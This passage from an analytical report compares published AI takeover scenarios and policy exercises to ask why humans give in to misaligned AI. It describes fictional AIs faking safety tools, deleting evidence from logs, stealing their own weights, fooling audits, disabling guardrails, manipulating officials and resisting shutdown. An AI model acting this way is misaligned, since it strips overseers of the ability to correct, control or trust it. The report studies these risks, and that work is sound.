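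Persuasion therefore has its clearest effects after humans have probably lost their chance to stop. It could still have mattered in November, when Agent-5 asked for autonomy. But in September and October, when humans had their best chance, the arguments for continuing came from other humans.

### Would an ordinary lobbyist have been enough?

The AI Futures Project similarly claims, in a box headed "Superpersuasion", that the story would make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at "politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc." as a typical corporate lobbyist. This would lower only Agent-5's political skill. It would still be the world's best AI researcher, running as 400,000 copies.

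The box gives some reasons why the job is easy. Many important people already believe a plausible story about why Agent-5 deserves trust, so Agent-5 only has to reinforce it. They are also busy worrying about the opposition party, voters, jobs and China.

The claim is true but uninformative for the September and October decisions, since Agent-5 doesn't exist yet. It also seems right for the grant of autonomy, because the committee is already inclined to say yes and OpenBrain's leaders want the same thing as Agent-5, so an average lobbyist with astonishing prototypes to show would probably have succeeded.

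The fake interpretability tool is compatible with the claim only because the claim leaves Agent-5's scientific ability intact. A lobbyist can present a fraudulent safety test without being able to build one. If Agent-5 had been both an average lobbyist and an average researcher, OpenBrain's experts would have had a good chance of finding the flaw. So the claim shows that the story doesn't need superhuman charm, but the story still needs an AI that can deceive the best specialists about how its own mind works. Choosing which evidence to hide takes political judgment, but a fairly ordinary operator with access to the company's email could work out what would alarm the committee.

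The lobbyist claim is less convincing for 2028 and after. In a note on the military build-up, the AI Futures Project suggests that every wargame and simulation shows Agent-5 to be the best strategist the United States has. Strategy is one of the skills that the claim assumes are only at a lobbyist's level. At that level, Agent-5 could still offer the generals better weapons, but they would have less reason to put it in command.

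It would also have more trouble with the public, most of which dislikes OpenBrain in July 2027. A year later people are losing their jobs and are happy about it, because Agent-5's copies in government manage the transition so well. Booming tax revenue would make this easier for anyone, but lobbyists have rarely made mass unemployment popular. They also usually face lobbyists on the other side, whereas Agent-5's opponents can't hire anyone comparable to it.

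Agent-5 also has to avoid getting caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tries to manipulate officials 100 times. If it were only as skilled as a typical lobbyist and officials noticed 1 percent of its attempts, its chance of never being caught would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If they noticed only one attempt in 10,000, the chance would be 99 percent. A human lobbyist who gets caught may lose a client, but an AI already suspected of scheming might lose everything. Agent-5 could lower the risk by trying less often, and in the story it does mostly follow the rules, but a less skilled Agent-5 would have needed more patience or luck.

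AI 2027 is probably right that humans could have lost control without superhuman persuasion, because the claim holds up best for the decisions made while people could still stop. But an average lobbyist might not have managed everything Agent-5 does afterwards.

### When believing the AI is in everyone's interest

The causes have mostly been separate so far, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* combines them. This essay was posted in early 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Its writer has run several of the *AI 2027* team's tabletop exercises and thinks most players underestimate how persuasive the AIs would be.

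The writer thinks a powerful AI would be an adviser whom people benefit from believing, rather than the salesman they imagine. The essay describes a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million of emergency repairs and a collapse in the politician's approval rating. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage. Later it says that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has published graphs that make the adviser's record look bad, and constituents are writing in about an issue the adviser said to ignore. The politician doesn't realise that all of this supporting evidence traces back, directly or indirectly, to the same AI.

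The AI here needs very little eloquence. The politician believes it because it has been right before, because the people nearby believe it too, and because ignoring it went badly last time. Anyone who stops to check everything will also be slower than rivals who don't. On this reading, much of the persuasion comes from the leaders' stake and a small-scale version of race pressure. This makes it harder to remove one cause at a time, because an official with no competitors would need the AI less and so have less reason to believe it.

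The writer claims only that the AI could convince people of slightly crazy beliefs, such as that a trusted colleague is a traitor. It couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

One objection is that governments adopt technology slowly, so a misaligned AI wouldn't reach the people who make the important decisions. The writer points out that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He also promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon". This answers the objection about access, but summarising a document for an official is very different from advising on whether to go to war. Officials may start asking AIs for that kind of advice as the AIs improve.

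Another objection is that people are stubborn when they have reasons not to believe something. The writer replies that the AI can usually fit its request to what the person already wants, for instance by explaining how agreeing would help them get re-elected. Careful checking is the hardest defence for an AI to get around, but the writer doesn't expect most officials to do it.

Sceptics also say that somebody will notice the lie and speak up. The essay responds that the AI increasingly decides which documents an official reads and how to summarise them, so the correction may never reach the official. If it does, opposing arguments will outnumber it. The essay cites tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe. But they had a large financial stake in that belief, so they are a better example of motivated reasoning than of people deceived by an adviser.

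A second AI might expose the first, but the writer isn't sure it would want to or be in a position to. Even if two AIs argued in front of an official, the official might freeze, pick a favourite, or put the disagreement down to an ordinary mistake. Some would become more distrustful of AI in general, but the writer expects them to lose out to people who trust it.

The slowdown ending partly supports this last prediction. OpenBrain stops trusting its best AI and loses its lead within about two months. It recovers because the government has helped it buy other companies' computing power. So distrust is a disadvantage, but a government can sometimes offset it. An individual politician who refuses to use AI has nobody to do this for them, though elections are infrequent enough that the refusal might not hurt them for a year or two.

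One commenter doubted that any of this would matter much unless the AI was superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. Human technical advisers are often misaligned too. They exaggerate threats from their own field and have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter also suspected that developers would restrict what AIs could say about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

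The writer answered that the AI might not need to be that good at persuasion. Most of its influence would come from a visible record of success and from control over what people see. Human advisers have been less dangerous because each could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking. An AI that works as both executive assistant and chief strategist could take over much of that thinking.

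The commenter then agreed that people would probably be strongly tempted to defer to AIs between Agent-4 and Agent-5 on every strategic question; they had been picturing weaker AIs, between Agent-3 and Agent-4. But they still objected to calling the problem persuasion, since the argument hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is. In this report, advice that changes a decision counts as persuasion even if the adviser isn't especially persuasive, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word.

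People already defer to AI without any persuasion. Another commenter mentioned a British police force that helped keep Israeli fans out of a football match. Part of the evidence it cited was an earlier visit by their team that an AI had made up. Apparently somebody just didn't check the claim, and nobody suggests that the AI was trying to keep the fans out.

The essay explains trust in AI generally better than it explains trust in a particular AI after a warning. An official could rely on Agent-5 for budgets and still ask somebody else whether Agent-5 is loyal. In *AI 2027*, the worried researchers would gladly have answered. The combined reading holds only if officials stop asking. The October decision to treat Agent-4 as probably fine gives them a reason to stop before Agent-5 has advised them on anything.

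### Where the danger begins

If race pressure and the leaders' stake are the main causes, an AI becomes dangerous once it is valuable enough that people won't switch it off and capable enough to take over later. In *AI 2027* this happens by September 2027, when Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 doesn't need to be good at talking to people, so a company that waited for alarming results from its persuasion tests would act too late.

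On the combined reading, the danger begins when officials start to defer to the AI, probably between Agent-4 and Agent-5. That point depends on the officials as well as the AI, so testing the AI's capabilities wouldn't be enough to locate it. It would help to track how often officials overrule the AI and how often anyone checks its advice against a source that doesn't rely on the AI. By mid-2028 in the race ending, the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations.

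If humans would give in only to an AI that could persuade a hostile, well-informed committee, the danger would begin later, and it would be more reasonable to continue development while watching for that ability. *AI 2027* suggests a problem with this plan, because by the time Agent-5 might be that persuasive, it has designed much of the monitoring that would have to detect the ability. Faked evidence becomes a danger at a different point, when a company relies on safety tools that only its AIs understand.

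### Treaties, independent authority and limits on advice

A treaty helps most if race pressure is the main reason humans give in to misaligned AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Its authors, four of whom also worked on *AI 2027*, don't expect the leader of a race to be far ahead or to slow down alone.

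Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, dispute the usual claim that America must race because it couldn't tell whether China was cheating. The AI Futures Project also thinks the technical problem of verification is manageable. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that chips were switched off, and a hidden site with 5 percent of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast. That would be tolerable for a while, but in the long run it would favour whichever country was better at hiding chips.

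Based on the table, a treaty would probably have changed the September and October decisions, but only if it had been ready in time. In November the Americans turn one down. In 2029 they sign one, and it fails because the AIs designed it. *AI 2040* tries to address part of this problem by making AI research public as well as slowing it. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Such checks would help against wishful thinking even if China weren't involved.

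An independent authority over deployment would address the leaders' stake more directly. In October the executives vote on their own project, and replacing two of them with people who had no stake in it might have changed the outcome. Such an authority could also hold all American companies to the same rules. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies want government-backed rules because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

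A national authority would still hear that China was two months behind. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the dangers and continue anyway, perhaps because each thinks he is a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or the other companies' bosses. An American regulator could remove the worry about the other bosses but not about Xi. It would also need its own experts and tools, or the fake interpretability tool would reassure it as it would have reassured the executives.

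Limits on AI advice to officials make the most sense on the combined reading. The LessWrong essay suggests avoiding large shared memories across government, so that copies of an AI can't easily coordinate, and setting AIs with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies. To keep people from using AI to seize power, the AI Futures Project proposes setting clear public principles for how AIs choose their advice and letting many humans monitor the most powerful uses. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) includes legislation against bad persuasion. But a law against false statements might not catch Agent-5, which can do much of its persuading by choosing which true things to mention.

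None of these limits would have changed the votes in September or October, when no AI was advising the committee. They could have mattered from November, but only if they applied to everyone. A senator who gave up Agent-5 alone would lose to one who kept it, and a president who stopped taking its military advice would want proof that China's leaders had given up their own AI's advice. Limits on military advice, at least, would probably also need a treaty.

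## What drives capitulation in other takeover stories from 2024 to 2026

OpenBrain's leaders can tell themselves that Agent-4 probably isn't scheming. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, instead imagines a world where everyone knows that the AIs scheme, but people keep using them because they are so useful.

### Schemers that everyone knows about

*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) is Hobbhahn's median scenario for how an AI catastrophe would happen, though he allows that AI might instead go very well. In it, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and a year later the companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. The AIs regularly try to switch off guardrails that slow them down, and they try to deceive users and developers. Any that try to gain a lot of power get caught. The public dislikes this behavior,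 but the developers reply, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding."

The developers compare the accidents, some of them fatal, to those of self-driving cars. Hobbhahn thinks they are right in a strict sense, because the early systems do more good than harm. The critics worry about later systems, but the companies only ask whether the next model is worth using, and the answer always seems to be yes.

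Suppose, for illustration, that each new model brings 100 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. The first model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance grows tenfold with each new model. The expected harm from the first four models is 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units, so the first two are clearly worth using, the third breaks even, and the fourth does ten times more expected harm than good. But there is about a 99 percent chance that the first three cause no catastrophe, so a company that judges the fourth by their record will almost certainly use it. A fair-minded company could make this mistake, though one that profits from the fourth model has less reason to notice it.

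Several groups could stop the AIs in Hobbhahn's story. At least three companies are within six months of each other, and new training methods leak between them within a few months. Each company also has to keep its investors happy so they will fund the next increase in computing power, which makes a voluntary pause very unlikely. Most politicians treat AI as just another technology. The military and intelligence services worry more about somebody else reaching superintelligence first than about losing control of it, and they share control with the companies under an arrangement neither side fully understands. The president has no emergency plan for getting out of the race.

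If anyone survives, the people involved will each blame somebody else, with excuses like "my hands were bound because the other country was racing". Hobbhahn thinks motivated reasoning is part of this, but so are time pressure, real uncertainty and the fact that many of these people understand their own incentives correctly.

The AI hardly needs to persuade anybody, because everyone is racing already. A misaligned AI has an incentive to stress the danger of coming second, but removing its encouragement would change very little. Hobbhahn guesses that it will chuckle at how easy its position is. Removing a single rival probably wouldn't change much either, since each company and country has several reasons to hurry.

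A rogue AI is only one of the story's five possible endings. The others are a war, a disaster such as a pandemic caused by a malicious group using AI, a seizure of power by one company, and a seizure of power by one country. Hobbhahn finds this unsatisfying and would much prefer to point to a single cause.

### Whether Sable needs anyone's permission

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a takeover story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes. If an AI can escape, it may not matter whether anyone gives in to it.

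The YouTube channel AI in Context made a 40-minute video of the story and listed its changes, quoting the original, in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Sable spends sixteen hours working on math problems across 200,000 chips. If each number string it thinks with counted as one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when the book came out, but it doesn't because a proof would attract attention.

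Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen clever tricks that worked on earlier models. One of these should raise an alarm, but Sable comes up with so many new ways to think that it ends up thinking in something like a different language, and the alarm doesn't go off. Galvanic will also train Sable further on its answers the next day. While solving some of the problems, Sable repeats certain thoughts so that this training will reinforce them in future copies.

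Sable then steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is watching. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, says that Sable gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic, while intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. From this point on, Sable doesn't need anyone's consent, because the stolen copy would keep running even if Galvanic switched off the official version.

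Galvanic's decisions before the escape matter a great deal, though. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the moment when Galvanic keeps going despite the warning signs "in a sense, the point of no return". They think a sufficiently paranoid company would have shut Sable down, tried perhaps three other clever plans, and given up on building such an AI when the warning signs persisted.

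This is only a borderline case of capitulation, because Galvanic knows less than OpenBrain does. Galvanic's best trick has failed without its noticing, and nobody writes a memo accusing Sable of scheming. The warning sign Kraus picks out is that Sable thinks in a language its interpreters haven't made much sense of. That is weak evidence of misalignment, since a harmless AI might do the same. But it is a strong reason to distrust any test that relies on reading the AI's thoughts, and Galvanic doesn't seem to draw that conclusion.

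AI in Context's video leaves out the new language and has Sable think in ordinary text and run as many separate copies, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a big technical breakthrough. The change makes the humans' decisions more important, because a company that can read most of its AI's thoughts is more likely to see a warning and has less excuse for ignoring it.

In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they gave Galvanic AI supervisors and honeypots (fake opportunities to misbehave) so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. They expect the most reckless companies to be much less careful, and those are the ones that matter, because a superintelligence still gets built if three companies refuse and a fourth goes ahead.

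If, for illustration, each of four companies independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four would do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With ten companies, it would be about 35 percent. An executive can use this arithmetic as a reason not to hold back, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that executives already argue "Better me than them!" This is race pressure, but it comes from other companies in general, not especially from China.

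Kraus thinks the story makes everyone else too passive. The world has no meaningful AI regulation, hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus calls this unrealistic now and seriously implausible for a time when AIs are as capable as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity is one of the weakest points in the story, but they expect real companies to make more and stupider blunders than Galvanic. Kraus's objection seems stronger for the intelligence agencies than for the company. Investigators who had heard about AI hacking for years would at least consider it, whereas a company in a hurry could easily miss a problem that triggered no alarm.

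Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* is similar in that human consent stops mattering early. Clymer presents it as a nightmare, not a prediction. An AI called U3, built by a company called OpenEye, escapes its makers' control, tricks the United States and China into a war, and releases biological weapons. The people it deceives with fabricated evidence aren't capitulating, because they are deciding whether to fight each other, not whether to trust U3. OpenEye had its chance to refuse earlier, when it was handing more and more of its research to U3.

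### Losing control without a scheming AI

In "Why did you pick this setup?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch several alternatives to opening the story with Sable's escape, including one with no breakthrough. In that one, AI spreads slowly through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and things are mostly fine until one ordinary day, when the AIs become able to cut humans out if they work together.

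*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AIs don't work together or want power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and lose much of their reason to look after them. A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens, and one funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same.

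Competition drives companies to hand decisions to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each earn 10 while humans make their important decisions. If one hands those decisions to AI, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both do, each earns 6, because they have competed away the gains and lost something in the process. Each company does better by handing over whatever the other does, so managers could do it even if they fully understood that both companies would end up worse off than when they started.

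No AI has to persuade anyone, and nobody has to be biased. This isn't capitulation to a misaligned AI by the definition used so far, since every AI in the example may be doing exactly what its owner asked. The warning signs would include falling wages and politicians who depend less on votes, which probes inside a model would not detect.

People could vote to tax the AI companies, share out the money and keep humans in charge where it matters, and this is probably the best reason for hope. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that as people lose economic influence, they lose political influence too, because wealth that no longer depends on them can buy political influence and shape what they read and watch. Voters may therefore lose the means to fix the economy just as they start to need them. A lot depends on whether voters act early, while companies and governments still need them.

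This story would be essentially the same without AI persuasion. Removing competition would slow the process but might not stop it, because a monopoly would also benefit from cheap labour.

### A closer race that the President stops

The AI Futures Project has tested how its story *AI 2027* changes when the race between companies is closer. In Steven Veld's scenario, OpenBrain starts 2027 only a month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, with China's DeepCent more than six months behind. Some of the humans give in even sooner than in *AI 2027*, but the President shuts Agent-4 down.

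Veld's second deliberate change was to make Agent-4 fight back when people try to stop it. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. With so many changes, the different outcome can't be due entirely to the number of companies.

The closer race does make the companies less careful. In the spring of 2027 some executives want more time to fix their models. Others reply that they need the revenue and investment from an early release to build the next data centres, and they win the argument. A hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely matters, and four patients in intensive care die of overdoses. The logs show that Neuro-2 knew about the risk and didn't tell the engineers.

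NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 percent to 9, compared with 7 percent at Elaris and 3 percent at OpenBrain. After more training, the company begins using Neuro-3 internally, although it can't rule out that the misalignment has only become more subtle. It does so because OpenBrain's lead is growing and there is "no time for paranoia". Race pressure causes this capitulation, and the feared rival is another American company.

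But the early releases also show the public what AI can do. The deaths set off protests from people already angry about losing their jobs. Congress makes the companies hand over their best models for national security testing and spends $1.5 billion on research on understanding and controlling AI. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, officials are much more ready to act than their counterparts in *AI 2027*.

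They also have a second AI that can test it. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris' model, Elara-3, to examine each other, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 isn't. Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, but they conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and that a misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training. That rules out a compromise in which OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 and keeps using it.

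In the break-even model, p is now above one half. If pausing has an even chance of losing the lead, the threshold for pausing is 62.5 percent, so a president who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AI takeover might still continue. But the United States can keep running Elara-3. If that lowers the chance of losing the lead to 30 percent, the threshold falls to 37.5 percent, and even that president should shut Agent-4 down.

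Veld deliberately put little emphasis on extra race pressure, because OpenBrain in *AI 2027* already devotes so little to alignment that more competition could hardly make things worse. Releasing powerful models early and having a greater variety of them matter more. With more leading companies, one of them is more likely to build an aligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that one of them is also more likely to build a catastrophic AI. Veld accepts this but is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

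One reader thought the public reaction was far too strong. The reader argued that terrorists kill people all the time, that a hospital accident would be in the news for a day, and that an AI might have to kill about 10,000 people to change policy that much. This may be too cynical, because the deaths in the story come on top of mass unemployment, but four deaths do seem like a small number to explain so much of the plot.

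Kokotajlo found the upheaval a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He also admitted that a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". The flaw matters because a decision to stop works only if the AI can't get around it.

Veld's Agent-4 gets around the shutdown because it expected trouble and had already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. At DeepCent, the copy allies with the main Chinese model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. When Chinese experts ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the American results, it encourages them to doubt the findings. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is more deeply aligned than Elara-3, and that the Americans shut it down for refusing to support their ambitions. Chinese leaders find this easy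 to believe because they already thought America wanted to dominate the world.

The persuasion works, with help from motivated reasoning, but DeepCent then freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, because it still worries about sabotage and its own model is by then nearly as good. Like the Americans, the Chinese can be careful about Agent-4 because they have another model to use. Unfortunately, that model is Deep-1, which they now call Deep-2, and they don't seem to suspect it.

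### The governments that take Agent-4 in

Agent-4 copies itself to data centres around the world before DeepCent freezes it. On 5 November it leaks its weights on every platform it can reach, then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. The letter, as Veld and the AI Futures Project imagine it, is the most detailed piece of persuasion in any of these stories.

Agent-4 claims that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It grants that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust America even less, because the Americans are building a superintelligence, have far more computing power than everybody else combined, and will finish in under a year. It says that a country that runs it could catch up, watch everything it does and shut it down at any time, and that countries that refuse will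 fall behind those that accept. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that its abilities are useful for personal and political gain.

Much of this is true, since America is racing to superintelligence and has most of the chips. The lies are about why the Americans shut Agent-4 down and what its goals are, and an official in Brasília or New Delhi would have trouble checking either.

The United States responds by restricting trade with anyone who hosts Agent-4. It offers governments that don't host Agent-4 a share of 15 percent of its AI computing power, with access to its best version of Elara-3, if they let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies also get limited voting seats on the committee that oversees American AI. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4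 for low-stakes tasks.

These governments have an official American warning and can refuse Agent-4. But they have no comparable AI, and the American offer would leave them dependent on the United States. In the break-even model, their r is close to 1, and if they think American domination would be half as bad as an AI takeover, their threshold is 62.5 percent. A government could therefore believe the American finding of "more likely than not" and still host Agent-4. Refusing looks even less worthwhile if a dozen other countries are hosting it, because a single refusal wouldn't prevent a takeover.

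Race pressure therefore seems to be the main cause, with persuasion nearly as important. Some of these governments would probably have tried Agent-4 without the letter, because the weights were free to download. Fewer would have risked it if they had heard only the American report about it. A different American offer might have worked better than a rebuttal, since these governments wanted an AI that Washington couldn't switch off.

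Once inside, Agent-4 creates demand for its services by helping hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs. Crime then falls sharply for governments that give it police and cyberdefence work, so an official who checked the statistics would find that it had kept its promise. By late November, when war looks likely, many countries have put it in charge of aiming drones and cruise missiles.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 still put their chances of a successful takeover at only 10 percent. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start a wider war, they offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The White House hears the terms and accepts them because it sees no better option, while other governments hear only about an arms control treaty.

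The Americans are giving in to a threat here, not to flattery or wishful thinking. But they heard about the threat from Elara-3, which received the offer privately. It had already talked them out of ignoring the ultimatums from Russia and China. Their trust is justified because Veld made Elara-3 honest, but an equally persuasive liar could have told them much the same thing.

### An AI that persuades people on its owner's behalf

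Persuasion plays a larger role in Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025), but it helps a human take power. Kastner assumes that companies can give AIs the goals they intend, that checking an AI's goals is harder, that OpenBrain has a commanding lead, and that its CEO wants power. The team's estimates of the chance that some CEO becomes a dictator this way, if AI doesn't take over first, range from 2 to 20 percent.

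In July 2027 the CEO fears that the government will push him aside. He talks to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no record of their conversations. As they discuss secretly making OpenBrain's AIs loyal to him, he becomes more convinced that it might work. In August he tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the access he lacks. Copies of Agent-3 then corrupt the training data so that Agent-4 will appear to follow OpenBrain's rules while serving the CEO, and Agent-5 will inherit the same loyalty.

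By the time the White House sets up an Oversight Committee, the CEO has nearly won. Some members consider seizing power, but Agent-4 scares them off by exaggerating the risks. Later Agent-5 writes the CEO's speeches, tells him what to post, quietly sabotages his rivals and adjusts social media to favour him. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. The CEO gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, and eventually runs the country from behind a figurehead president.

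Characters repeatedly bring up the race with China, mostly as an argument, and it is very useful to the CEO, who cites it to put off oversight. OpenBrain and its committee use it to get the government to merge the country's AI projects under Agent-5. The heads of the rival American companies, which are three to six months behind OpenBrain, distrust the CEO and demand to have their own AIs audit Agent-5, but Agent-5 fools the audit. They still object. They do feel some envy, and officials attribute their objections to it. The officials also consider it unthinkable to give up the best AI while China is close.

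This resembles capitulation, except that Agent-5 is misaligned from everyone's point of view but the CEO's. Agent-5's political skill matters more here because the CEO wants people to accept him as their leader, whereas Agent-5 in *AI 2027* eventually has no use for people. The CEO could probably have staged a military coup through the back doors Agent-5 hid in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but he doesn't need to.

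One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that slight sabotage and slightly biased media would make a big difference unless the AI was wildly superhuman at politics. That seems right, since a small bias could decide a close election but probably wouldn't create a worldwide personality cult. However, the CEO gained his advantage in August, in a step that required administrative permissions and a few obedient employees, not a persuasive AI.

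The AI Futures Project points out that an AI that serves the CEO looks basically the same from outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later, and he can't inspect its goals. If he has guessed wrong, he is the one who has capitulated, because an AI told him what he hoped to hear about his own plan.

### What is left when governments call off the race

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. Their agreement makes AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries deter one another from cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction", a computing version of nuclear deterrence.

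The introduction also explains why companies are going ahead in real life. The AI Futures Project writes that the industry has "convinced itself" that people can work out how to control a superintelligence "on the fly", which is an accusation of motivated reasoning. This seems to conflict with the project's other explanation, that company heads understand the dangers and see themselves as the lesser evil. But that explanation comes directly after a passage about a tiny group gaining control of the world's only superintelligences, so the project may well mean that executives are fooling themselves about controlling the AI while seeing clearly how much power they could get. Neither explanation involves AI persuasion.

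It is hard to prove that anyone has convinced themselves of something. Companies have fixed many problems as they came up, and an executive might honestly expect that to continue. The accusation would be stronger if executives demanded better plans from their rivals than from themselves.

The alternatives to Plan A are Plans B, C, D and S, which stand for the other main ways the United States could respond or fail to respond. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, had used the letters A to D to rank situations by how willing people are to slow down. In his Plan A, a strong international agreement mostly ends the race. In Plan B, the American government helps its companies gain enough of a lead to spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C, the government does little, but the leading company is willing to use up its own lead of a few months. In Plan D, the company isn't willing,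 and at most a few dozen worried employees do what they can.

On this ranking, OpenBrain is in Plan D in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, which falls somewhere between Plans B and C, the company gives up its lead and the government helps it get the lead back. Plan S seems more drastic than any of these, since one reader, Csaba Tóth, associated it with the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

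Plan A removes much of the race but doesn't show that leaders would agree to this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes "only good choices" while other countries behave naturally, including by trying to thwart it. Tóth objected that the plan assumes politicians will have accepted the AI safety community's views by 2028. Tóth thinks most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that an angry public might push them to take over the AI companies instead of negotiating a treaty. If Tóth is right, the remaining causes of capitulation are politicians who don't see the danger and companies that would rather not see it.

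### The main cause in each story

| Story | Main cause | What in the story supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer's U3 | Escape and force | U3 gets out of OpenEye's control and turns to war and biological weapons |
| Hobbhahn's chaos | Racing by everyone, and AIs too useful to give up | Developers admit to the scheming and answer that the AIs are good at coding |
| Yudkowsky and Soares' Sable | Carelessness before the escape, concealment after it | Galvanic keeps going despite warning signs, and an alarm fails to go off |
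| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual loss of control | Competition, without a scheming AI | Institutions that replace people stop depending on them |
| Veld's three companies: NeuroMorph | Race pressure from an American rival | It uses Neuro-3 without ruling out misalignment because OpenBrain is pulling ahead |
| Veld's three companies: the host governments | Fear of American dominance, then persuasion | Agent-4 tells leaders to distrust America more than they distrust it |
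| Kastner's CEO | A human's ambition, then persuasion | The CEO corrupts the AIs' training before they begin to promote him |
| *AI 2040*, on real companies | Motivated reasoning and racing | The industry has "convinced itself" that it can work out control as it goes |

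## How companies and exercise players have responded to warning signs

Players in policy exercises and staff at real AI companies have had to respond to warning signs without, as far as anyone knows, an AI persuading them. Any who carried on despite the signs show that people can give in without a superpersuasive AI, while any who stopped as their rivals kept going show that race pressure isn't always enough to make people continue.

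Neither exercise players nor company staff provide a clean test of whether race pressure or AI persuasion makes people give in. Players lose no money when they shut down an imaginary AI, and company staff use real AIs for so much of their work that it is hard to rule out the AIs' influence.

### A race with no AI at the table

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, people play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The players compete to build AI, but no AI character tries to persuade them.

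Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. They found that AI races were destabilising, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their countries', and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Unexpected crises could also dramatically change the course of a game.

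So people can race hard with no AI urging them on. But the exercise is designed to explore races, and players who know that may race because they think they are supposed to, which weakens the evidence. The findings are also based on patterns that facilitators noticed, so they don't show how many groups saw a specific danger and continued anyway. Still, the agreements suggest that competitors will sometimes try to stop together, even in a game about competing.

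### A rogue AI that never speaks

RAND, an American research organisation, has put officials in a situation closer to a takeover story. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. The players acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to advise the President.

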